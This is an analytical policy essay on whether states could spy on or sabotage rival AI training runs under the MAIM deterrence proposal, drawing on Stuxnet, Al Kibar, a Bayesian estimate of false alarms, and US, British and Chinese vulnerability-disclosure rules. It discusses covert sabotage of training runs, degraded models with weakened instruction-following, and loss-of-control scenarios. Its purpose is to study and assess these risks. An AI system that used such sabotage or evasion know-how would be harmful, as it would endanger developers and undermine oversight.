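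The example for the first problem is DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than leading American models, and its makers partly credited better algorithms. Arnold quotes The Cipher Brief, a security publication, which reported that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

In some ways, this example supports hacking. An analyst counting DeepSeek's chips would have underestimated the company, whereas one reading its research notes might not have. But DeepSeek had released a public preview of the model in November 2024, two months before the shock. Washington was surprised partly because too few influential people were paying attention, and stolen files would not have changed that.

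Speed is a harder problem for spies. Arnold worries that a laboratory could deploy a breakthrough, or lose control of it, before rivals have a clear picture of it. The rivals' leaders would then have to choose between waiting for better information and attacking based on what they had. Each side would know the other faced the same choice, which might tempt both to strike early.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections give a rival months or years to respond, rather than the days or weeks other critics had described. Israel took six months to go from obtaining photographs of the Al Kibar reactor to striking it, and it had a fixed target and a fairly clear deadline, the reactor's startup. An agency that needed six months to understand an AI project would have time to respond if the dangerous phase lasted two years, but very little if it lasted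 eight months.

Dispersal affects the two great powers unequally. At least a dozen American laboratories are developing leading models, by Arnold's count, and their security is lax. Leading Chinese companies are probably harder to infiltrate because they have close ties to their government, which they must assist on request and which faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Many of them publish their models, which partly makes up for this, but only after the training run. China would probably see more of American projects than the United States would see of Chinese ones, which matters because the policy is supposed to reassure both sides.

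Hendrycks and Khoja, who do not claim that observation is easy, mainly answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to build superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. Without an agreed framework, they argue, frightened states would lash out anyway. They want governments to signal in advance what they would treat as intolerable, keep talking, and over time add verification to espionage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, similarly argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so they "need not rely on espionage alone".

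MAIM's proponents are right that it did not create the visibility problem, but that does not make hacked files easier to interpret, and their proposal requires a fine distinction. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which means fully autonomous AI research and development, as distinct from today's AI-assisted kind. Bot Mutiny reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's research was therefore still AI-assisted. But researchers there also described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions could come soon. A rival's analyst who had stolen only those messages might well have reported that the recursion was starting.

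Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a rival that hardens its project against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency gives "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. Dismissing those demands would be informative, but hardening, like commercial secrecy, is weak evidence of belligerence. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself urges states to protect model weights from theft.

### Isolated networks and lost access

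A government that expects hackers can put its project on a network with no connection to the internet. An intruder then needs a person or a device to carry software in and information out. Hendrycks and colleagues made their claim about Slack and iPhones for "most companies", and a covert state programme is likely to be an exception, because it can ban phones from the building and keep all discussion on its own machines.

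Researchers on an isolated project can't easily use outside tools or work from home, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending a project properly would take time and effort that a competitor cannot spare. This is a good reason to expect weak security at a company in a commercial race. It applies less to a state that is secretly breaking an agreement, because its law-abiding rivals have slowed down, so it can work more slowly too.

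People also break the rules. If Makovsky's account is right, the secrets of Al Kibar got out because Othman took them to Vienna. An AI project could leak the same way if a manager copied test results to a laptop for a ministerial briefing. An agency can wait for such a mistake, but it can't count on one before the training run ends.

Even good access may fail when it is most needed. If the reports stop, analysts have to decide whether the target installed a patch, discovered the intrusion, or moved its staff to a new network to begin something secret. Analysts most need to detect a move to a new network, which also makes sense for the target because a project usually gets new equipment and tighter rules when it becomes important. An agency that wants unbroken coverage therefore has a reason to keep several undisclosed security flaws in reserve.

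### Evidence meant for the spy

A target that discovers an intrusion can leave the compromised account in use and decide what the intruder finds there. A government hiding a forbidden training run could keep false computing records on the systems it expects rivals to read. Arnold expects this kind of disinformation, meant to understate progress, and adds that advanced AI could make it more effective.

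Hacked access could also turn up false evidence of guilt. A third country that would gain from a clash between its rivals might plant documents to provoke one. Officials sometimes hint at capabilities they lack in order to deter an enemy. Documents can also mislead a spy without anyone intending it. Staff who want a bigger budget may tell their superiors that superintelligence is a few months away, and a spy who reads the memo has no good way to tell whether they are exaggerating.

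At Al Kibar, the CIA could check the stolen photographs against the building. To fake them, someone would have had to build a convincing reactor interior or forge pictures well enough to deceive several groups of experts. Forging a month of chat messages and some test scores takes far less work, especially with AI to write them. Satellites give only a partial check on such files. If the stolen records describe a run that needs 200 MW and the site has only 50 MW, something is wrong with the records. If the site has 1,000 MW, the run is physically possible, but the analyst knows little more about whether the records are true.

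### How far should a find change a government's mind?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that how far hacked access can be trusted depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. As an invented example, suppose there are 2,000 cases in which a government wonders whether a rival is carrying out a forbidden training run. The rival is doing so in 100 cases (5%) and is innocent in the other 1,900.

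Satellite analysts raise an alarm in 60% of the guilty cases and, by mistake, in 20% of the innocent ones. If 5% of 2,000 cases are guilty, that makes 60 correct alarms and 380 false ones. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a forbidden run from 5% to 14%, so an accusation based on it would still be wrong about six times out of seven.

Suppose the agency now hacks all 440 and finds evidence of a forbidden run in 70% of the guilty cases and 5% of the innocent ones. It then has 42 correct finds and 19 mistaken ones, so when it finds evidence, the probability of a forbidden run rises to 42 out of 61, or 69%. If deception raises the share of innocent cases with incriminating files from 5% to 30%, there are 114 mistaken finds and the probability is only 27%.

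| Evidence | Guilty cases that fit | Innocent cases that fit | Probability of a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Satellite alarm | 60 | 380 | 14% |
| Alarm, then incriminating files | 42 | 19 | 69% |
| The same, with deception | 42 | 114 | 27% |
| Alarm, then nothing found | 18 | 361 | 5% |

The last row is the most encouraging for supporters of hacking. When the agency searches and finds nothing, the probability of guilt falls from 14% back to about 5%, which could persuade a nervous government not to act. This assumes the guilty are careless. If they keep their forbidden work on isolated networks, so that a search finds only 20% of it, 48 guilty cases will also appear clean, and finding nothing will lower the probability only to about 12%.

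Deeper access would make a find only modestly stronger evidence of guilt. If the agency found evidence in every guilty case but still wrongly found it in 5% of innocent ones, a find would raise the probability of guilt to 76% instead of 69%. Halving that error rate would raise it to 82%, even if the agency still missed 30% of guilty cases. An agency with a limited budget may therefore do better to check the files it has than to break into more systems.

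A 69% probability may be enough to demand an inspection, but it is poor grounds for sabotage, because nearly a third of the targets would be innocent.

The calculation also assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, given the rival's guilt or innocence. An innocent rival that has triggered a satellite alarm must be no more likely than other innocent rivals to have files that look incriminating. But both mistakes could have the same cause, such as a large civilian computing project that puts up new cooling towers and fills its staff's messages with talk of an enormous training run. If the rate of mistaken finds among innocent rivals that triggered an alarm were 15% instead of 5%, the 69% would fall to 42%. Analysts can add to the problem because they tend to read messages from a site they already suspect as evidence of guilt.

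A government can reduce this risk by looking for more evidence that forgery or an honest misunderstanding would be unlikely to produce. In June 2007, three months after the reported theft in Vienna, Israel sent soldiers to within a mile of Al Kibar to take more photographs and bring back soil.

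## Could the same access stop a training run?

Israel eventually destroyed Al Kibar from the air. People who favor hacking AI developers hope a state could stop a dangerous training run with less force, by using the access it already has for spying to interfere with the computers.

### MAIM and its ladder

Under MAIM, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose it, a state would escalate in steps, starting with espionage against a rival's AI project. If the spies find something alarming, the state moves to covert sabotage, so that the training produces a disappointing model for no obvious reason. If that is too weak, it turns to overt cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply. The next step is physical attacks on the same targets, though Hendrycks and colleagues consider these probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI.

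The proposal relies more on the threat of attacks than on the attacks themselves. A government that expects its rivals to disable a project before completion has less reason to start it. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is to make the forbidden act fail. Deterrence by punishment threatens some other harm, such as sanctions, that would outweigh the gains even if the act succeeded. Most steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are denial, and the top step is punishment.

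Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. They give Stuxnet one sentence, but it is the best-documented case of a state using hacked access to break a rival's machinery. That makes it the best available test of the middle of the escalation ladder.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Aanonsen's *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (2025) retells the origin of the operation, mostly from journalists' interviews with American officials. The Bush administration feared that Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz would lead to a nuclear weapon, and Israel was pressing for an air strike. President Bush did not want to back a strike or rely on talks alone, so he asked for a third option. The United States and Israel then spent years planning and simulating a cyberattack.

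A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Natanz had thousands of them in groups of 164, called cascades. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security firm Symantec, concluded that Stuxnet's final goal was to change the code on industrial controllers and hide the changes from the operators. At Natanz, Stuxnet altered the centrifuges' speed while the control room displayed normal readings from weeks earlier. According to Aanonsen, the managers blamed human error.

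The plant's control systems had no internet connection, so someone probably carried the program in on a removable drive without knowing it. According to ICS-CERT's *Primary Stuxnet Advisory*, a US government warning, Stuxnet used four zero-days. It also used a fifth flaw that Microsoft had already announced and the Conficker worm had also exploited.

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz enrichment plant, out of a peak of 8,692. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred this from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant. They considered causes other than sabotage, such as a badly made batch, but a bad batch would not explain why the machines took so long to fail. Iran's centrifuges also often broke without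 sabotage, and officials close to the IAEA said that failures could reach 10% a year. The Stuxnet malware may therefore have destroyed, within a few months, about as many machines as Iran could otherwise lose in a bad year.

Stuxnet's limited damage appears to have been partly deliberate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) describes an earlier version of the malware, apparently active by late 2007, that interfered with only a third of the cascades in one part of the plant. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

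The attackers also seem to have known the plant very well. Stuxnet checked for particular makes of equipment before acting. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used that equipment, and the IAEA did not know either. If Natanz was the target, the sabotage depended on information that even regular inspectors lacked, which suggests long and detailed spying beforehand.

Stuxnet spread by copying itself, and most of the computers it reached had nothing to do with enrichment. By the end of September 2010, it had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, over 60,000 of them in Iran, according to MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011), which summarises Symantec's findings. In one account, a programming error in an update let the worm escape from the plant on an engineer's computer. Symantec's evidence suggests that it was spreading outside from the start. The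 worm recorded the time of each infection, and Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to five organisations in Iran that the attackers had hit between June 2009 and May 2010.

Because Stuxnet attacked only when it found the right equipment, it left other people's machinery alone. But its spread exposed it, and a security company identified it in June 2010. By the time of the American advisory, two of the four zero-days it used already had patches.

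### How much did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Albright and colleagues wrote in 2010 that Stuxnet had failed if it was meant to destroy every centrifuge in the plant, but might have succeeded for a while if it was meant to break a limited number and stay hidden. In a follow-up reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), they called the effect "significant" but found that Iran had kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. The plant's output rose during the months in which the centrifuges broke. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) describes hundreds of replacement machines arriving despite sanctions on nuclear equipment.

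Others doubt that Stuxnet achieved much. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, thinks it produced at best "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate". Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of its impact circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggests that it may even have helped Tehran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her argument that the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden and encouraged Iran to tighten security.

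The Cato Institute also points out that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how fast the stock would have grown without Stuxnet. Albright and colleagues noted that the plant's output, though rising, was far below what its centrifuges should have achieved. Barzashka's suggestion of a net benefit has a similar weakness, since Iran might have expanded and secured the plant anyway. Production figures also cannot show how many controllers the worm infected. Three years after its discovery, the security expert Ralph Langner wrote in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that no information existed on that number.

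The evidence suggests that Stuxnet caused little more than a temporary setback. Later saboteurs evidently thought more damage was needed. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* describes a fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and an explosion and blackout there the following spring. Even so, by June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, according to Iran International, over twice the peak number before Stuxnet's damage showed.

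Stuxnet looks more successful if its main purpose was to keep Israel from bombing Natanz, which Israel did not do until June 2025. But diplomacy was under way for many of the years in between, so Stuxnet can be only part of the reason.

### From centrifuges to chips

An AI developer is in some ways a harder target than Natanz. The Iranian centrifuges ran close to the speed at which their aluminium rotors would fly apart, so a false command could destroy them. A cyberattack on a training run will usually spoil or interrupt the computation but leave the chips intact. The unfinished model is also easier to replace, because developers regularly save copies as it trains.

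Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they are likely to notice interference well before the end and can then go back to the last good copy of the model. David Abecassis makes this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence.

Suppose the developers of the 100-day run from the earlier example save a copy of the model every day, and someone begins to corrupt the training on day 60. If the staff notice the next day, they lose about a day's work, plus the time it takes to remove the intruder. If they notice on day 80, they lose about three weeks. If they find out only when the finished model performs worse than expected, they lose about 40 days, or the full 100 if they can't tell which copies are sound. So a single successful attack delays them by a little over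 three months at worst, plus the time the investigation takes.

The MIRI essay also notes that Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. It predicts that attacks meant to destroy AI hardware will fall short too, because the chips may be of different makes and at sites run by different organisations, and because operators can switch off the power once they notice the attack. The argument about variety is weaker for a single data centre with 145,000 identical chips than for a run that a state has divided among twenty sites.

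Ordinary failures could hide sabotage at a data centre, as they did at Natanz. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcome of a training run is hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. Meta's Llama 3 run had almost eight unexpected interruptions a day, so the engineers might not have noticed one or two more. But these would hardly have slowed the run, because a team used to so many interruptions has software and staff for recovering from them. An attacker who wants to delay a run by weeks has to do something more conspicuous, or something subtler that takes longer to prepare.

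The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer has generalised this difficulty. In his view, as Aanonsen summarises it, increasing a cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to reduce the other two. Stuxnet fits this pattern fairly well, since it caused unusual physical damage but took years to prepare, and its makers could not control where it spread. A government that learns of a dangerous AI project six months before completion would not have that long. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that states have not had enough at stake to attempt more, and that repeated operations can add up. AI also speeds up exploit development, which makes Stuxnet's schedule a poor guide to 2026, but it does less to shorten the spying needed to learn how a particular site works.

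### Delay, degradation and denial

Sabotage by hacking seems able to delay a rival's model, and perhaps to make it worse than its developers intended. To prevent the rival from ever building it, the attackers would have to repeat the sabotage for as long as the rival kept trying.

How much a delay is worth depends on how far ahead the target is. Wildeford and Delaney estimate in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that China was about six months behind the United States between 2022 and 2025. Losing two or three months would remove a good part of such a lead, which might satisfy a follower that only wants to avoid falling far behind. A delay that short would be worth little to a government that wants nobody to build the model.

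War games provide a little evidence. The MIRI essay describes two exercises in which teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly, and Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped development. He concedes that the sample is small. The outcomes also depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

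In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. He starts with a 70% chance that China will expect a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will set American development back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. By his own definitions, though, the first two steps already produce the delay, so its probability is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Both figures cover missile strikes as well as hacking, so the chance that hacking alone would delay development by six months must be lower.

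Physical attacks can do more than cyberattacks. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* concluded that the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025 had "effectively destroyed" Iran's enrichment programme, which Stuxnet never came close to doing. But Iran still had enriched uranium, as well as centrifuges it had made but not yet installed.

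AI computing may be easier to replace. In a 2026 model of missile strikes on AI infrastructure, destroying as much as 90% of a country's AI chips barely changes the date of superintelligence, because each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's. Strikes on the few factories that make advanced chips cause a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but they work best early, when governments have the least evidence of danger. By the last year of development, no combination of strikes delays superintelligence by more than three years. The attacked government can recover much of the loss by giving its surviving chips to its leading developer.

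The model assumes that the country keeps racing after it is bombed, and it depends on uncertain forecasts of chip production and of how quickly more computing power speeds up research. Still, if destroying most of a rival's chips delays it by only a few years, a cyberattack that leaves the chips working will probably cause a shorter delay, unless the attackers can repeat it many times.

### Deterring a rival without a clear line

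Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage could deter anyone the way nuclear weapons do. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as an unmistakable act to respond to, missiles the victim can see coming, and a counterattack that is very likely to succeed. They judge that mutual sabotage of AI lacks four of the seven and may lack the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this holds MAIM to the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation, so the victim must know who attacked and still have weapons to fire. MAIM relies on the threat of disabling a project before it succeeds, and a developer can fear that without knowing which rival might carry it out.

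MAIM does not need the victim to identify the attacker, but covert sabotage is a poor way to send a warning. It works best when the developers blame their failures on bad luck, and then they don't learn that anyone objects to the project. The managers at Natanz who suspected human error had no reason to slow down. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and a government could announce its readiness while keeping each operation secret. Its rivals might then suspect an attack whenever a failure is unexplained, including the several a day that large training runs have anyway.

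The critics also object that MAIM has no clear threshold. Wildeford and Delaney ask where China should draw the line if the United States approaches superintelligence gradually. A developer could take many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line, and argue that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid.

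The grid is a convenient example because everyone notices a power cut, but the automation of research produces no such event. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign government would find it harder still to tell when AI had completely taken over the work. Vague threats may well make a developer more cautious, but they don't establish when the government making them should attack.

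Another worry is that sabotage would come too late. Abecassis thinks autonomous research could turn into superintelligence too quickly for a rival to notice and respond, and that a line drawn at autonomous research leaves almost no margin for error. Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect a slower process, reply that governments could agree on earlier lines once they had inspections. But the MIRI essay calls it circular to win inspections by threatening sabotage, because the threat isn't credible unless a state can tell when the line has been crossed, and it needs inspections to tell. This is only partly true, since satellites and spies can provide some information without inspections. The construction of very large data centres would be much easier to monitor than what AI does inside them, and Abecassis recommends moving the line towards construction.

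Hendrycks and Khoja also defend the more modest aim of diverting resources from research. A government that ignores the threat and builds anyway has to spend money and effort on protecting the project. This is plausible, but the same need for protection is a reason to expect that sabotage would push AI development into better-guarded and less visible places.

### What sabotage costs the spies

An agency that uses its access to disrupt a project can usually no longer monitor it. Once the target discovers the sabotage, its investigators look for the way in, close it and search the rest of the network for the same intruder. The agency could use separate routes for spying and sabotage, but it would then need more undisclosed flaws, and a thorough investigation might find both routes.

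Stuxnet shows that the loss need not be immediate. If its earlier version was active by late 2007, the attackers had more than two years before anyone identified the worm. After that, they lost the use of the zero-days as software makers patched them, and Iran had good reason to look for other intruders.

The saboteurs at Natanz could also learn about the damage from IAEA inspectors, who kept visiting the plant and reporting how many cascades were running. Those reports provide much of the public evidence about the damage. A covert training run has no inspectors, so attackers would have to judge their success through the access that the attack had put at risk.

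The strikes of June 2025 had a similar effect on the inspectors. The attackers destroyed most of the machinery but afterwards knew less about what was left. Iran International reports that the IAEA lost access to every safeguarded site except the Bushehr power plant after the strikes, and described a "loss of continuity of knowledge" about Iran's uranium. That November, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) noted that the agency was relying on satellite images and that the location and status of the stockpiles remained open questions.

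### A degraded model may be more dangerous

If a state secretly degrades a rival's training run instead of stopping it, the rival still gets a new model, and someone will probably use it.

Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have done so, and that the United States might then be afraid to use its own models for sensitive work. He counts this as a benefit to the saboteur, because it would make military dominance harder to achieve. The benefit depends on the Americans knowing or suspecting that something is wrong. If they don't, they may give important work to a model with faults that their safety tests were not designed to find.

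Interference that lowers a model's average test scores may leave its dangerous abilities intact. It might weaken the training that makes the model follow instructions, or make its behaviour harder to predict. Developers who fall behind schedule without knowing why may also cut safety testing to catch up. These arguments are based on how training works, not on any known case. They matter most to a government whose main fear is that its rival will lose control of a powerful AI. For that government, an attack that visibly halts the run is safer than one that secretly degrades the model, although the visible attack is more likely to provoke retaliation.

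## How do governments decide whether to keep a vulnerability?

A government that wants to watch or sabotage an AI project with zero-days has to keep those flaws secret from the software's maker. In the United States, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) governs the decision to keep a flaw secret or disclose it. "Equities" are the interests that different parts of the government have in a flaw. The National Security Agency (NSA) may want to use it, while the Department of Homeland Security wants it fixed at hospitals and power companies.

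Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* recounts that the US government created the review process in 2010, but most agencies ignored it until 2013. Michael Daniel, a cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, says that only the NSA was reviewing its flaws in those years, and that it did so internally. The process remained classified until 2014. That year, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that websites use for encryption, and Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, denied this and supported its denial by revealing that a formal review existed and favoured disclosure. It did not mention that most agencies had ignored the review for years.

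### From discovery to decision

The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter, sets the current U.S. rules. An agency must submit any flaw that is not publicly known and that the government has found since February 2010, when the first version of the process took effect.

The agency sends a description of the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing the flaw or restricting knowledge of it. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Those with a stake in the flaw then have five business days to agree with the recommendation or object. If the agencies and their technical experts can't settle an objection among themselves, it goes to the Equities Review Board.

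The board meets monthly. Its members come from the Departments of State, the Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security, and from the CIA, ODNI and the White House budget office. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. If the members can't reach a consensus, they vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.

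If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it should tell the maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it, it reconsiders every year until it chooses to disclose the flaw, the flaw becomes public, or it is fixed some other way. If the government learns that criminals or foreign states are exploiting the flaw, members have one business day to reconsider. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

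### What the board weighs

The charter sorts the considerations into four groups, and the defensive group is the longest. Members consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, whether users can protect themselves without a patch, and whether enough people would install one. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it fixes, so disclosure may at first endanger users who are slow to update.

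The second group covers intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. It includes the flaw's value against high-priority targets and whether the agency could get the same results another way. The remaining two groups, commerce and international partnerships, cover the damage to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if its knowledge of the flaw came out.

None of these considerations has a numerical weight. The charter gives priority to disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw, and the board decides what counts as overriding. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for judging the risk. Even Microsoft struggles to judge it, because other companies build its code into medical devices, cash machines and industrial equipment, and Microsoft doesn't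 know how many of these there are. An agency can usually describe the benefit of keeping a flaw by naming a target. The people who would benefit from disclosure are harder to count, and their only representatives on the board are the government departments that look after their interests.

### What never reaches the board

Paragraph 5.4 of the charter exempts flaws covered by agreements with companies or foreign governments from the normal review. A seller who wants to offer the same zero-day to several customers will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, and an allied intelligence service may share a flaw on condition that the Americans keep it secret. The paragraph also exempts some flaws because they involve sensitive operations. Agencies must report exempted flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are, but the detailed rules are in a classified annex.

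Some secrecy of this kind is hard to avoid, because allies would stop sharing flaws in confidence if the United States disclosed them. But the exemption for purchases gives an agency that wants to avoid the review a reason to buy a flaw instead of looking for one. The public is no safer when the agency buys the flaw, and may be less safe if the seller has other customers.

The exemption for sensitive operations matters most for monitoring AI, because an operation against a rival's most secret AI project would probably be among the most sensitive an agency ran. Without seeing the annex, outsiders can't tell whether the board would ever review a flaw intended for such an operation.

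### Thirty-nine flaws and no retention rate

The government has long said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws that go through the process. The only published count is in ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. In fiscal year 2023, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept in an earlier year and then reconsidered. The number that makers later patched "is unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it.

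Calculating the share the government kept also requires knowing how many flaws agencies submitted. If the board disclosed 90% of the new flaws, agencies submitted about 32 and the board kept three. If it disclosed half, they submitted 58 and it kept 29. Both cases fit the published figure, and neither includes the flaws that paragraph 5.4 exempts.

The board released ten flaws it had earlier decided to keep, so it must have been holding at least ten at the start of the year. If it usually kept only three a year, those ten would be more than three years' worth, all released in one year. That is possible, but the board may instead have kept more in earlier years than the 90% figure suggests. That figure may also include flaws that agencies exploited for years before disclosing them. Nobody outside the government knows why the board changed its mind. Perhaps other hackers had found the flaws,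 or the flaws had stopped being useful.

The best-known outside estimate of how many exploitable flaws the NSA holds is a decade old. In a talk reported by Fortune (2016), Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict, put the number in the dozens, based on interviews, public documents and budget figures. Most of his audience had guessed hundreds or thousands.

Congress receives more information than the public. Under a 2019 law, reproduced on congress.wiki, the intelligence committees get a classified annual report on how many flaws agencies submitted, how many the government disclosed and how many were exempt. The committees could use it to calculate what share of the reviewed flaws the government kept. Only the totals for disclosed and patched flaws must be public. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 page, said the committees still received too little information for proper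 oversight. The aide wanted to know how often agencies with offensive missions outvoted those with defensive ones, and how many decisions followed an appeal.

The law also requires public figures going back to 2018, but only the 2023 page is known to have been published. No later count or revised charter appears to be public as of December 2026. The government has therefore not kept the promise of annual reports that Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, made when he released the charter. He said the reports would help disprove "breathless claims" about massive stockpiles. He may have been right about the stockpiles, but the single page published in nine years is too little evidence to confirm it.

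### The argument for keeping some flaws

Joyce also made the government's fullest public case for keeping vulnerabilities, in a statement reprinted on the legal affairs site Lawfare (Sauter 2017, *Document*). He wrote that exploits produce intelligence, help identify attackers and provide evidence of crimes. Disclosing every flaw would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", he argued, because criminals and hostile states would keep looking for flaws and using them. He said he knew of no country that disclosed every flaw it found.

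The disarmament comparison is only partly apt. Unlike giving up a missile, disclosing a flaw protects a country's own people from anyone else who has found it. Joyce's answer is that American agencies can't see which flaws their adversaries hold, so the flaws they disclose are unlikely to be the same ones. The strength of this answer depends on how often two parties find the same flaw. If they rarely do, an agency that discloses a flaw loses a source of intelligence and the public gains little protection.

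The intelligence argument for keeping a flaw is stronger for some flaws than for others. Joyce did not defend keeping every flaw, and *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) notes that the NSA itself wanted to disclose some because they were so dangerous. The decision is hard when the agency has a valuable target and the public also relies on the software.

Critics also object that the process is easy to change. New America's Open Technology Institute welcomed the charter's transparency on the day it came out, but warned in *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017) that any administration could undo the rules "with the stroke of a pen". It wanted Congress to put the process into law. Congress has since required only reports. Agencies must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit, but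 they don't need permission. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration making retention the default.

Officials may also feel pressure to keep more flaws because China seems to have a better supply. *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines* (Uren, 2025) describes an Atlantic Council report suggesting that the United States must strengthen its exploit development to remain competitive. If officials compare the US stock with China's, each disclosure looks like a loss, even when it protects Americans.

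### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published its own process in November 2018. GCHQ too prefers disclosure by default, and it reviews the flaws it keeps at least once a year. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and passes disagreements to a more senior board. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks, chairs the committee that oversees the process. The defensive side therefore has more formal influence than in Washington, where the NSA serves as the secretariat. However, the centre is part of GCHQ, so the British process relies less on departments with independent interests.

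The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, oversees the British process from outside. This process too exempts some flaws, including those that partners have already considered and shared. An American agency and GCHQ could therefore both hold a flaw that only one of them had reviewed.

China has published no comparable procedure for weighing disclosure against use. Under its rule on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product has two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The rule also bars researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

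China's two-day reporting rule has a plausible defensive purpose, since it also requires companies to fix their products and helps the state warn other users. But two days is usually too short to develop and distribute a patch, so the Chinese government learns of many flaws while they are still exploitable. Chinese agencies could therefore get some zero-days from mandatory reports, whereas American agencies mostly have to find or buy theirs. The published rule does not show how often this happens.

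None of the three systems gives foreign users a say. A British hospital that runs American software depends on a board in Washington whose priority is the American public, although the board also considers relations with allies.

### A flaw in a chat program

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in an American workplace chat program. An attacker who exploits it can read everything in an employee's account. Banks, hospitals, allied ministries and most American AI companies use the program. So does a foreign AI laboratory that the NSA suspects of preparing a forbidden training run.

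The defensive case for disclosure is strong. Millions of people depend on the program, and they can't protect themselves against a flaw they don't know about. The maker runs the service on its own servers, so it could fix the flaw for nearly everyone within days, without relying on customers to install patches. The flaw also exposes American AI companies, and a foreign intelligence service that found it could spy on them.

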